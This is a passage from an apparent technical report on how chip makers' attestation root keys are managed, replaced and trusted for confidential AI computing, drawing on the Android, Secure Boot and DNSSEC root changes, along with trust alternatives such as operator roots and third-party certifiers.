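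An owner can prepare for both cases by getting verifiers to trust a spare root in advance. If someone steals the active key, verifiers only have to delete it, and the spare takes over. But the owner then has two keys to guard, and a thief could forge evidence with either.

### New roots for new products

AMD avoids most of this work by using separate roots for its Milan, Genoa and Turin processors. It adds a root for a new generation and leaves the existing ones in place. Verifiers need an update to support a new generation anyway, so they can add the root at the same time. No chip moves from one root to another, so cross-signing is unnecessary. AMD can retire the Milan root when relying parties stop accepting Milan machines.

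This gives future chips a new root but does nothing for existing ones. If someone stole the Milan root key, the Turin root would not help owners of Milan servers. AMD would have to create another Milan root and go through the emergency procedure, or give up attestation on that generation. Verifiers also accumulate roots, because AMD's root certificates last 25 years. A verifier that accepts every generation it has supported depends on several keys, including some for hardware that few people still use. Anyone who stole the oldest key could forge evidence that the verifier would accept, unless the relying party has set a minimum generation.

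NVIDIA creates new intermediate keys for a product under an existing root. The four lowest ones listed for the VR NVL switch tray are numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17, and the gaps suggest that NVIDIA has created or reserved others. A verifier that pins the root accepts all of these keys without an update, so NVIDIA can replace them easily, but doing so does not change the root.

Intel would need the most changes at once, because it has a single root and replacing it would affect every verifier of Intel evidence. Expiry won't require a replacement before the end of 2049.

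A manufacturer root is easier to replace when few organisations run verifiers. If a customer uses NVIDIA's remote attestation service, NVIDIA can change the pinned root on its own servers, and the customer may not notice. A customer that runs its own verifier has to make the change itself. Customers may check evidence locally to depend less on the manufacturer, but this also makes the manufacturer's root slower to replace.

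### Android's attestation root

Google replaced a hardware attestation root in 2026, which makes Android the closest precedent for AI chips. An Android phone can attest that a cryptographic key belongs to its secure hardware, and a bank's server might require this attestation before it allows payments. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* tells developers not to fully trust an attestation unless its certificate chain ends at Google's root key and no certificate in the chain has been revoked.

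Four years before the change, Google (2022) announced on its developer blog that the root would eventually move from an RSA key to an ECDSA key, which uses a different signature method and is much shorter. The announcement accompanied Remote Key Provisioning, a system in which phones obtain attestation certificates from Google over the internet. Google divided the servers so that the one that checks a phone's identity does not see the keys the phone submits for certification, which prevents Google from linking those keys to the phone later.

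Phones that fetch their certificates online can move to a new root without new hardware. According to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, Google introduced the new root alongside the old one in February 2026, and from 10 April, phones with Remote Key Provisioning used only the new root. The overlap therefore lasted six to ten weeks, which is short for a company that updates its server software once or twice a year.

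A server that had only the old root would reject genuine phones, even if its developer had followed Google's instructions when writing it. *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation* (2026), a post from Protectt.ai, warns that a server that does not trust both roots rejects most modern phones. Protectt.ai sells app security, and its warning does not show how many services made the mistake. Servers still need the old root too, because phones with certificates from the factory cannot switch in the same way.

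### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates

Secure Boot checks the signatures on a computer's start-up software before the software runs. The computer makes this check itself, using trust anchors stored in its firmware, so a replacement anchor has to reach every machine.

Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes four parts:

- The Platform Key (PK) usually belongs to the computer's manufacturer.
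- The Key Enrollment Key (KEK) authorises changes to the two lists below. A computer can have one from Microsoft and others from the manufacturer.
- The Allowed Signature Database (DB) contains the certificates for software that may run.
- The Disallowed Signature Database (DBX) lists software that must not run.

Anyone with a KEK can update both lists, so Microsoft can use its old KEK to add new certificates to the DB, much as an old root can sign a new one. The PK holder must sign a new KEK, so Microsoft depended on the computer makers for that step.

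The original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011, and key ones expired on 24 and 27 June 2026, according to Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 and 10 June updates push Secure Boot certificates to more eligible PCs* (2026). This was the first such expiry since Microsoft introduced Secure Boot. It affects every device made between 2011 and late 2024, according to PC Perspective's *Updating The Expiring Secure Boot Certificates Is Sure To Go Without A Hitch* (2026). Microsoft distributed replacements dated 2023, mainly through Windows Update. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) covers systems as old as Windows Server 2012.

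Pureinfotech's *Microsoft explains the security risks of Secure Boot certificates expiring in 2026* reports that Windows 10 computers without paid security updates do not get the new certificates. Notebookcheck warned that on some other machines, Windows Update could try to install them and fail because the firmware would not accept or keep them.

Microsoft says that these machines start normally and still receive standard Windows updates, but they enter what it calls a degraded security state, in which they may miss future protections for the start-up process. Their owners can easily overlook the problem. Microsoft was still dealing with it after the June dates. On 29 June, it published advice for people whose devices could not be updated, and it scheduled July question sessions for computer makers and operators of virtual machines.

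The change also affects attestation, because a computer with a TPM normally includes its Secure Boot keys and lists in its start-up measurements. New certificates change those measurements, and a verifier that has not updated its reference values may reject a healthy machine. Microsoft issued separate guidance for confidential virtual machines on 13 May.

### The DNSSEC root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures so that a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, can detect a forged answer. All signatures lead to one trust anchor, the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key and publishes its details through its IANA functions.

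The first KSK came into use in 2010, and ICANN planned to replace it in October 2017. Some of those involved feared that, in the worst case, 13 percent of internet users would be unable to look up names. To find out who was ready, the operators used a new feature that makes resolvers periodically report the keys they trust. Resolvers do this by sending a specially formatted query to the root servers, according to Verisign (2025), which runs some of those servers.

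The reports from resolvers in 2017 were confusing. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers reported keys that had never been used for the root. Others reported the new key on one occasion and only the old one on another, perhaps because several machines shared an address. ICANN postponed the change by a year. An account on CircleID (2017) supported the delay because the reports gave a lower bound on how much might break and there was no urgent security reason to proceed. The engineers used the year to contact developers whose software lacked the new key and operators who were not using that key.

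ICANN replaced the DNS root zone's key-signing key (KSK) on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption, far below the level at which ICANN would have gone back to the old key. Arends's slides, *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, mention fewer than ten reports of trouble, and two outages that the change might have caused at internet providers in Ireland and Vermont.

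#### The key ceremonies

IANA usually holds four public ceremonies a year, and members of the internet community take part. At a typical ceremony, the KSK signs the keys that will sign the root's records for the next three months, so it can stay offline the rest of the time. Another group of seven people holds parts of a backup, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

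IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the date and agenda of each ceremony, including routine work such as replacing participants and destroying old HSMs. Anyone can see from this list when a root key was created and when its last copy is due for deletion. For the manufacturers' roots, the table in the third section mostly gives this information as "not stated".

The list also includes a failed attempt. IANA generated a new KSK in 2023, but the HSMs that held it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. Wessels and Arends explain that the key would have outlasted its hardware, so the operators bought HSMs from another company and generated a new key in 2024. A chip maker with a 25-year root will see its HSMs go out of support several times, and may have to move the key to new HSMs if it doesn't want to replace it.

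#### The change of October 2026

The second replacement took three years from the new key's creation to the planned deletion of the old one. The dates come from IANA's list of ceremonies, *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024), and *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | A ceremony generates the new key, KSK-2024 |
| 24 July 2024 | IANA publishes it for software makers |
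| 11 January 2025 | It appears in the DNS beside the old key |
| 10 February 2025 | Resolvers that update automatically begin to trust it |
| 11 October 2026 | It replaces the old key for signing |
| 11 January 2027 | Planned revocation of the old key |
| 29 April 2027 | Planned deletion of the old key |

The 30 days between January and February 2025 are a safety measure that gives the rightful owner time to notice a false key. A resolver that sees a new key with a valid signature from the old one waits 30 days before trusting it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that an attacker who introduced a false key would have to keep control of the infrastructure for more than a month.

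By July 2026, more than 95 percent of the resolvers that send reports trusted the new key. Wessels and Arends found that adoption followed almost the same curve as in the first change. About 3.5 percent still listed the original key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019, so deleting a trusted key can take longer than adding one.

On 15 October, ICANN announced that it had completed the switch to the new DNS root zone key as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes two individual cases. An administrator reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains, and emails went undelivered. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware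 contained only the old key.

Such failures are much rarer than a five percent gap in the reports might suggest. Many of the systems that reported only the old key probably served few users or did not check signatures. The reports also omit systems that do not send them, possibly including the router. The reports still helped ICANN compare the two changes and decide whether to continue.

Chip makers would need something similar to know when they can retire a root. They can tell from requests to their certificate services which chip someone is checking, but not which root the verifier has pinned. Verification software could report the pinned root, though some customers run local verifiers so that the manufacturer learns less about them.

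The long standby period also gave DNSSEC a spare key. For the 20 months before the switch, most resolvers trusted KSK-2024, so ICANN could have turned to it if the old key had been lost or compromised. There is no spare immediately after a switch. The next key is due in April 2027, and resolvers will need time to start trusting it.

### Quantum computers and the next replacement

RSA and ECDSA signatures are secure only while nobody can compute a private key from the public key. A large enough quantum computer could do this with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. Every verifier contains the root's public key, so an attacker would not need access to an HSM or a chip. All RSA and ECDSA roots would be compromised at about the same time, and none of the old keys could be trusted to sign a new one.

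Manufacturers therefore have to make the change before such a computer exists. Signatures are in one respect less urgent than encryption, because an attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it in 2040, but cannot use a signature forged in 2040 to deceive a verifier in 2026. But roots and chips stay in use for so long that manufacturers lose much of this extra time.

Two of the replacements described above would have to be followed by another, because a quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break ECDSA as well as RSA. Google's new Android root uses ECDSA. For DNSSEC, Domain Brief reports that ICANN plans to generate an ECDSA key in 2027 and phase out the RSA key in 2029, although Hackaday expects the next major change to bring quantum-resistant signatures.

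One reason for the delay is that quantum-resistant signatures can exceed the usual size limit for a DNS response and force a switch to a slower connection method, according to Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC*. Cloudflare began testing these signatures on its public resolver in September 2026. Full protection would require support at every level from the individual domain to the root.

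Attestation evidence would grow too. Asad and colleagues give ECDSA P-384 as the signature method for AMD's attestation reports. A signature of this type takes 96 bytes and a public key another 96. In the strongest version of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant method that NIST standardised in 2024, they take 4,627 and 2,592 bytes. For a chain of three certificates and a signed report, with one method used throughout, the keys and signatures add up to:

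ECDSA P-384: 3 × (96 + 96) + 96 = 672 bytes

ML-DSA: 3 × (2,592 + 4,627) + 4,627 = 26,284 bytes

An ordinary network connection can easily carry 26 kilobytes. The increase matters more in small security chips, which have little memory, and in formats with a fixed space for the signature. The measurements can keep using SHA-384, because quantum computers weaken it far less than they weaken these signatures.

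A new root alone would not protect an old chip. If the chip still signed with ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer could compute its private key from its certificate, whatever signature method the root used. A firmware update might add a new signature method to the chip. But if the chip's read-only start-up code accepts firmware signed with RSA or ECDSA, the attacker could also compute the firmware-signing key, load their own firmware and read the chip's secrets. Chips need quantum-resistant checks in their start-up code before they leave the factory, so a new product generation is the natural point for the change. Relying parties would eventually have to reject older chips, even those with new certificates.

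## What power does the holder of a root have?

Replacing a root key protects verifiers from someone who stole the old key, but the same manufacturer controls the new one. The manufacturer's power comes partly from the root key and partly from the associated firmware keys and services. Outsiders would notice some uses of this power much sooner than others.

| Power | How it works | Could outsiders notice? |
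|---|---|---|
| Certify a key that is in no genuine chip | An intermediate key signs a certificate for a key pair made on any computer | Hardly, because the certificate looks like any other |
| Sign altered firmware | Chips accept firmware that has the manufacturer's signature | Only if they obtain the altered file and examine it |
| Refuse or revoke certificates | The certificate service withholds a certificate, or a revocation list names it | The machine's owner notices the effect at once, but may not learn the reason |
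| End support for a product | The manufacturer stops assessing the chip, which then loses its good status | Yes, because the status changes for everyone |
| Set the terms of verification | The manufacturer chooses reference values, minimum versions, licences and default settings | Mostly, because verifiers need this information |
| Learn who verifies what | Verifiers send requests to the manufacturer's servers | They can see the requests, but not what the company records |

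An attacker can get a false key certified without holding the root key. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD keeps its root key in hardware security modules and uses it only to certify intermediate keys. Anyone who can get AMD's certificate service to sign a key of their choice can therefore create a fake chip.

A manufacturer may be able to sign false reports as an existing chip, without inventing one. *TEE Anchor* states that manufacturers know each chip's attestation key or the secret that produces it. If so, a customer's list of approved chips would not help, because the manufacturer could impersonate a chip on the list. Asad and colleagues write that only the secrets in a chip's fuses can produce its signing key, but AMD may have kept a copy of those secrets. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says users have to assume that the manufacturer does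 not know these keys.

Altered firmware can do more damage than a false key. A false key works only against people who send their data to a fake machine, whereas altered firmware could read the data in a genuine one or report the approved measurement for unapproved software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the designer's authority to sign firmware updates among the risks of untrusted hardware. The manufacturer would still have to get the altered firmware onto the machine. Researchers could discover it in a general update, so a careful manufacturer would send it to only one operator.

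A chip without a valid certificate still computes, but it cannot attest. If a model's owner releases the decryption key only to attested machines, a machine with such a chip cannot run the model. According to Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, Intel could revoke compromised processors through its attestation system, and relying parties would reject them without any manual steps. Mithril Security presents this as a safeguard, but a mistaken or malicious revocation would take effect just as easily.

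The manufacturer can also collect information from routine checks. When someone requests an AMD chip certificate, AMD can see the chip's identifier, the time and the requester's network address. These requests don't reveal prompts or model weights, but over time they could show how many protected machines a company runs and who checks them. Customers can hide much of this by storing certificates locally.

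### A false certificate that passes every check

Suppose a law firm wants a language model to summarise confidential contracts. The provider promises to run an approved model in a TEE, where nobody can read the prompts. In fact, it uses an ordinary server that copies every prompt. The chip manufacturer has certified a key pair that the provider generated on this server. The law firm runs its own verifier, which gets the following results (the values are invented):

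| Check | What the verifier finds | What really happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | 3e91…, the number it sent | The server copied it from the challenge |
| Signature and chain | Valid, up to the pinned root | The manufacturer certified a key on an ordinary server |
| Revocation | No entry | Nobody has reported the key |
| Chip identifier | 77f0… in the report and the certificate | The manufacturer made it up |
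| Firmware version | Current | The server filled in the number |
| Software measurement | a4f0…, the reference value | The server copied the value for the approved software |
| Model manifest | c41e…, the approved hash | The server copied the publisher's hash |
| Connection key | The key of the firm's own connection | The connection really does end at this server |

The provider can look up or choose every value in the report and has a certified key to sign them with. The connection key check is accurate, but it only confirms that the firm is connected to the server that signed the report.

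A GPU from another manufacturer would not expose the fraud, because the provider could add genuine evidence from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer, as Chuang and colleagues did with a stolen Intel key. The false certificate is the only trace of the fraud, and the law firm has no public list of genuine chips to compare it with.

Researchers used stolen keys to forge an attestation and join the test network of a blockchain called Secret Network, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. They received the network's consensus seed, a secret meant only for trusted machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, warns that a manufacturer and a spy agency could together add a fake machine to a network in this way, possibly without detection. They could not necessarily decrypt data inside a genuine TEE that was already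 running.

### When one company fills every role

Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder. The airline neither builds the recorder nor controls who reads it after an accident. In attestation, the manufacturer corresponds to the recorder's builder and the verifier to the investigator. The comparison breaks down if one company is both, and each role it adds removes another obstacle to fraud:

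- A company that only certifies keys can create fake machines, but cannot reach the data in genuine ones.
- If it also signs firmware, it can change genuine machines. A verifier might still notice that the firmware's hash differs from the reference value.
- If it also publishes the reference values, it can approve the altered firmware's hash.
- If it also runs the verifier, it can issue a positive result without any evidence, or give one customer a different answer from everyone else. A relying party that receives only the signed result has no evidence to examine later.

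NVIDIA has all of these roles for its GPUs when a customer uses NVIDIA's remote verifier. A customer that runs its own verifier takes over the verifier role and can keep the evidence.

### The company, an insider, a thief or a government

A company that deliberately misuses its root has all six powers and controls most of the records that could expose it. An insider has only the access that comes with their job. An employee who adds a false key to the certificate service would probably leave an entry in its logs, and an honest employer has good reason to check those logs. The company can also require several people to approve each use of a key.

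Someone who steals a signing key can create certificates that never appear in the company's logs, so the company may not know about them. But the thief does not learn who verifies which machines and cannot change reference values signed with another key. The company also has a strong incentive to help its customers once it discovers the theft.

A government order could give officials the manufacturer's full powers and forbid it to tell anyone. Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, warned that courts or government agencies could take over such control of people's computers without the owners' knowledge. A government might also demand only the records of who verified which machines, without requiring any forgery. Internal controls that stop a dishonest employee offer little protection against such orders, because the managers themselves would have to carry them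 out.

### The dispute over trusted computing

Anderson was writing about an earlier plan to put attestation into ordinary PCs. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry alliance that included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, promoted the security chip now known as the TPM. Microsoft had a related project called Palladium. Critics expected film and music companies to use this technology to control what people could copy.

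In *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called trusted computing "treacherous computing" because the computer would contain keys hidden from its owner and obey rules set by others. Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that whoever controlled the infrastructure would gain enormous power, as if everyone had to use the same bank or lawyer.

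In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Schoen (2003) saw remote attestation as the main problem. Websites cannot reliably tell which browser a visitor is using, so they cannot force people to use a particular one. When Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away other companies' browsers, users got in by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Attestation would have let MSN detect this. Schoen also worried that manufacturers might secretly build the hardware incorrectly. EFF (2004) pointed out that the Trusted Computing Group's own design principles acknowledged a shift in the balance of power on the PC.

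Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed letting a computer's owner make the chip sign an inaccurate report. The owner could still find out whether a virus had changed the machine, but a website could no longer rely on the report. The TCG's members resisted the idea. An override would also make attestation useless for checking an AI provider, because the provider usually owns or controls the machine. Critics such as Schoen wanted to protect computer owners from outside companies, but a user of an AI service wants reliable information about a company's computer.

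*Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (Safford, 2002) defends the chip. Safford, who worked at IBM but was giving his own views, explained that the chip could protect its owner's keys and files without a certificate, which owners needed only to convince somebody else that the chip was genuine. One critic had suggested letting owners load their own root certificates. Safford replied that replacing the chip's built-in key made no sense as a way to prove the chip genuine, because only a key recorded by someone like the manufacturer could show where the chip came from. IBM had not recorded any keys, since no customer had asked. His defence works well for local uses of the chip, but it confirms that remote attestation depends on the manufacturer or someone acting in its place.

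In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman wrote that TPMs had failed as a tool for copy protection and were not dangerous. By 2022, he had added another saying that the threat was real again because TPM 2.0 supported remote attestation. He also cited Google's Play Integrity service, which checks whether a phone runs an official version of Android. Some banking apps rely on this check, so they do not work on GrapheneOS, a modified version. Google is using its power to set the terms of verification, and phone owners can avoid those terms only by giving up the apps.

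### Direct Anonymous Attestation and EPID

The dispute was also about privacy. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key, so websites could track a computer that used this key everywhere. Intel had already faced similar objections in 1999, when it gave the Pentium III a readable serial number. It dropped the number from later processors. The TCG's first solution was a *privacy CA*, a separate organisation that checks the endorsement key and certifies a fresh key for the computer to use. The privacy CA must certify every new key, and it could reveal the computer's identity to a verifier.

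*Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, removes the need for this go-between. It has two steps:

1. Join. An issuer, such as the manufacturer, checks that the chip is genuine and gives it a credential for a secret number x.
2. Sign. The chip signs a message and adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential or x.

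The verifier learns that some chip in the group signed the message, but not which one. The original scheme had a security flaw that researchers later corrected. Intel developed an extended version called Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) and used it for SGX, among other products. One public key typically covers a group of millions of chips, each with its own private key. In 2016, Intel said it had shipped more than 2.4 billion EPID keys since 2008.

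EPID can revoke a chip without identifying it. In simplified form, each signature includes a value B and a second value

K = B^x

where x is the chip's secret. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody has a practical way to find x from B and K. If a signature turns out to come from a compromised chip, the issuer puts its pair (B, K) on a revocation list. From then on, every chip must prove in zero knowledge that its own x does not fit any listed pair. The compromised chip cannot do this.

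If the chip uses a new random B for each signature, nobody can link its signatures. A verifier can instead require the same B every time. It then sees the same K, so it recognises a returning chip without learning which chip it is.

DAA and EPID protect a chip's owner from being tracked by verifiers. With blinded issuing, the chip can get its credential without revealing x to the issuer. But the issuer still decides who joins the group and can revoke credentials. It could also give a credential to a program on an ordinary computer. Anonymity would make this fraud harder to detect, because verifiers could not look up a chip identifier or notice the same one in two places. The schemes therefore limit only what others learn from an attestation. A verifier that downloads revocation lists from the manufacturer still reveals that it is checking something.

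AMD's VCEK and Intel's PCK certificates identify a particular chip or machine, so server attestation today is largely no longer anonymous. A cloud company needs anonymity less than a person with a home computer does.

### The case for a manufacturer root

Any system of this kind needs a trust anchor. *CA-less Mutual Co-Signing of Documents over a Unidirectional Visual Channel* (2026) describes a way to sign documents without a certificate authority, using keys attested by the signers' devices. The paper acknowledges that this only moves trust from the authority to the hardware manufacturer. The manufacturer is a natural trust anchor because it knows which chips it made.

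A provider can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an answer. The user then does not have to trust any chip maker, but still needs someone to confirm which model the proof refers to. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites a benchmark in which such a proof took about a minute for a network with only 18 million parameters. Protected GPUs, by comparison, add less than 7 percent to the running time of a model with 8 billion parameters. The proof benchmark is a few years old, so newer proof systems may be faster.

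A few well-guarded roots can be safer than many weak ones. If a verifier accepts any of n roots, and each has an independent probability p of being compromised in a year, the probability that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented p of 1 percent, the formula gives about 3 percent for three roots and 39 percent for fifty. It assumes that one root is enough to certify a chip. If a chip needed certificates from several independent roots, additional roots would make forgery harder. The argument also assumes that someone watches the few roots closely, but the public cannot watch the chip makers' roots as it can the DNS root key.

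A manufacturer that issued a false certificate would also damage its reputation if it were discovered, because the certificate carries its signature. It could, however, claim that its key had been stolen. Fear of losing customers probably deters manufacturers from visible acts, such as revoking chips without good reason, more than from secret forgery.

The best-known forged attestations came from outside researchers. Defuse's *Risk Analysis of Intel's SGX and Other TEEs* (2023) describes three attacks on SGX that exploited flaws in Intel's processors to obtain secret keys, which made forgery possible: Foreshadow in 2018, SGAxe in 2020 and ÆPIC Leak in 2022. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* discusses possible collusion between a manufacturer and a spy agency but gives no example. Neither work names a chip maker that has forged an attestation, though there may be a public case they don't cover. A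 competent forgery by a manufacturer would pass every check, so the absence of a known case is only weak evidence that no manufacturer has forged one.

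## Who besides the manufacturer could vouch for a chip?

Other organisations can certify a chip's key under their own roots, and a verifier can then pin one of those roots instead of the manufacturer's. This reduces dependence on the manufacturer only if the new certifier knows something about the chip that it did not learn from the manufacturer. A company that takes delivery of a server knows who delivered it and where it is, while one that only receives evidence over the internet has little to rely on except the manufacturer's certificate.

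| Who vouches | What it can check for itself | What this helps against | Whom the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's operator | Delivery records and the device itself | Theft of the manufacturer's root after delivery | The operator, and the manufacturer at the time of delivery |
| An independent certificate authority | The evidence a machine sends | A cloud provider that checks its own machines | The authority and the manufacturer |
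| A consortium with a list of roots | Its members' practices | Carelessly run or unknown roots | The consortium and the companies on its list |
| A government | Machines that its own agencies register | Unregistered machines on its networks | The government and the manufacturer |
| The data centre's owner | Where the machine is | Attackers with physical access elsewhere | The data centre's owner and the manufacturer |

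### The operator's own root

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, is drafting a specification that would let a company certify the devices it buys. The contributors work at AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. They use the term *PKI owner* for an organisation that runs its own root and issues device identity certificates under it. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

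1. Delivery. The device arrives with a certificate chain that leads to the manufacturer's root.
2. Challenge. The operator sends a random 32-byte nonce and names the key that it wants to certify.
3. Request. The device returns the public half of that key together with the nonce. It signs both with an attestation key from the manufacturer's chain.
4. Certification. The operator checks the signature and the chain, then signs a certificate for the key under its own root. The device stores the certificate in a spare slot.
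5. Use. A verifier asks for evidence under the operator's slot and follows the chain to the operator's root.

The signature in step 3 closes a gap in the SPDM standard for device authentication. In SPDM 1.3, a device signs a certificate request only with the key to be certified. That shows that someone has the private key, but not that the key is in this device, so an attacker could submit their own key. The procedure that the CHIPS Alliance documents for Caliptra, an open design for a security block inside larger chips, also lets the operator use the manufacturer's certificate to open a secure session before installing its own certificate.

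The operator relies on the manufacturer's root only in step 4. Suppose the operator certifies 10,000 chips in January, and a thief steals the manufacturer's root key in March. A verifier that pins the operator's root keeps accepting the 10,000 chips and rejects the thief's fake ones, because the operator never certified the fakes. But a fake chip delivered after the theft would pass step 4, so the operator would need other signs that new chips are genuine, such as serial numbers that the manufacturer sent separately.

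An operator that vouches for its own chips needs only one root in its verifiers, even if its machines come from several manufacturers. It can replace that root itself because it knows who runs the verifiers.

The manufacturer still signs the firmware and could use it to falsify the measurements of a certified chip. The operator's root also does not protect customers from the operator, which could certify a key on an ordinary server. The draft therefore allows a device to have several PKI owners at once. A tenant who leases the machine can check the manufacturer's chain and certify a key under the tenant's own root.

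#### Random data from the owner

Someone may have copied a chip's secret before delivery, and could then compute any key that the chip derives from that secret alone. Caliptra has a remedy called *field entropy*, random data that the owner can burn into the chip's fuses when it arrives. In simplified form, where H is a function that derives a key from its inputs:

factory identity = H(device secret)

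owner's identity = H(device secret, owner's random data)

A thief who copied the device secret at the factory can compute the first key but not the second, so the theft doesn't help if the operator certifies only the second. The same is true of a manufacturer that kept the secret, as long as its firmware does not leak the random data. The operator also has to protect or destroy its own copy of that data. The random data does not help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, as researchers did with the root seed of AMD's Milan processors.

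OpenTitan is an open design for a complete security chip. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* explains that the chip itself generates a random owner secret whenever it changes hands and derives the new owner's identity key from it. Either the previous owner or the chip's creator can approve the transfer, so the creator keeps some control after the sale. However, an unauthorised transfer would be detectable because the chip's owner identity would no longer match the one the rightful owner had certified. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, the creator's key endorses the owner identity, and the owner can have its own PKI endorse it too.

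#### Certificates that stop working when the software changes

Some of a device's keys also depend on measurements of its firmware and settings. A tenant might certify a key that depends on the operator's configuration and on the first part of the firmware that can change. If the operator alters either, the device derives a different key that no longer matches the tenant's certificate, so the tenant learns of the change without comparing any reference values.

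The Open Compute Project calls this deactivation and warns that it is reversible, because restoring the old firmware also restores the old key. An attacker could reinstall a vulnerable version after a security patch, and the tenant's certificate would work again. The tenant therefore also needs a way to revoke certificates, which the draft excludes from its scope.

#### What is missing

The parts of the draft on finding out which keys a device has, installing certificates, and requesting evidence under a particular certificate contain little more than placeholders. The part on confidential computing, the industry's name for work inside TEEs, is empty, so the draft gives no procedure for the keys that matter most for protected AI models, such as Intel's PCK and AMD's VCEK. The VCEK changes with the firmware's security version, so an operator might have to certify it again after every security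 update.

Other open-source projects are working on the same problem. OpenPRoT develops firmware for security chips, and its attestation specification covers the installation of owner identities.

Manufacturers also have to build devices that accept these certificates. One of the draft's contributors works at NVIDIA, but the security chips in NVIDIA's switch trays still accept only NVIDIA's own certificates. An operator with its own root therefore still needs NVIDIA's root to check those chips. The operator could also verify NVIDIA's evidence once and sign a statement of the result, which other systems would accept in place of the evidence. An outside company can offer the same service.

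### An independent certificate authority

DigiCert, a company that issues certificates for websites and devices, announced a third-party attestation service with Google Cloud in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments*, DigiCert acts as a "neutral third-party root of trust" and complements the cloud provider's own attestation.

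Trzupek, a senior vice president at DigiCert, describes the company's service in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*. Software on the customer's machine collects a quote from a TPM or Intel TDX and sends it to DigiCert. DigiCert checks the certificate chain and the signature, compares the measurements with reference values, and returns a signed token or certificate.

DigiCert is therefore a verifier in RFC 9334's terms. Trzupek himself gives it that role and names the makers of devices and AI models as endorsers and reference value providers. A relying party can pin DigiCert's root and ignore Intel's formats, but DigiCert's result still depends on Intel's certificate. In the law firm's case from the previous section, where the chip's manufacturer certified a key on an ordinary server, DigiCert would receive the same convincing evidence and probably approve it.

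The service is more useful as a safeguard against a cloud provider that would otherwise check its own machines, because DigiCert has no machines of its own to defend. But DigiCert developed the service with Google over a year, so it is a business partner of the company whose machines it checks.

Trzupek gives the example of a hospital scanner that runs an AI model for diagnosis. The model's developer wants to protect the weights, the hospital and the patient want to protect the scans, and the scanner's maker wants to know that nobody has changed the firmware. The regulator wants to see the hash of the version it approved. None of them is an obvious judge for the others, which is a good reason to use an outsider.

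Many scanners are too old for TDX, and some lack even a TPM. For these, Trzupek suggests a software TPM or the device's factory-issued cryptographic identity. He acknowledges that the second method proves only the state of files. A relying party should ask what kind of evidence a DigiCert certificate rests on, because DigiCert's signature could make weak evidence look strong.

In a demonstration, DigiCert issued a 90-day certificate for a TDX machine, and a key service then released the key to an AI model. The quote described the machine at one moment, so a relying party that looks only at the certificate could miss a later change for up to 90 days, unless DigiCert revokes the certificate and the relying party checks for revocation. DigiCert plans to repeat the attestation regularly and withhold keys if the measurements change.

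A group can also perform the check instead of a single company. In *Enhancing the Security of Rollup Sequencers using Decentrally Attested TEEs*, Cristiano, D'Antonio and colleagues (2025) had programs on a blockchain verify Intel quotes in public. This removes the need for a central verifier, but the paper concludes that Intel's certification service cannot be decentralised, because Intel is the root of trust for its hardware. Adding verifiers makes a dishonest check less likely, but all of them would still accept a false certificate.

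### A consortium's list of approved roots

Matter is a standard for smart-home products such as lamps and door locks. When someone adds a device to their home network, the device presents a certificate that identifies its vendor and product. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, the industry association behind Matter, sets the rules for these certificates in its *PKI Certificate Policy* (2024).

In Matter, several companies run roots, called Product Attestation Authorities, and the alliance decides which ones to approve. A device maker can run a root limited to its own products or get an intermediate key from another company's root.

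A company that wants to add a root must belong to the alliance and its Matter working group. It must also write a practice statement explaining how it meets the policy's requirements. The alliance must approve the statement before the company starts issuing certificates, and it also approves the audits of companies that issue them. The root certificates appear in a public ledger.

An intermediate key can issue certificates for only one vendor, and the root's owner can limit it further to one product. A thief who steals a lamp maker's intermediate key can certify fake lamps but not another company's locks. Roots without a vendor limit are more dangerous because someone who controls one could create intermediate keys for any vendor.

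A similar list for AI chips would let verifiers get the roots of AMD, Intel, NVIDIA and others from one place, and learn there when a manufacturer replaced a root. The consortium could also set minimum rules for key storage and key ceremonies, about which the manufacturers now publish very little.

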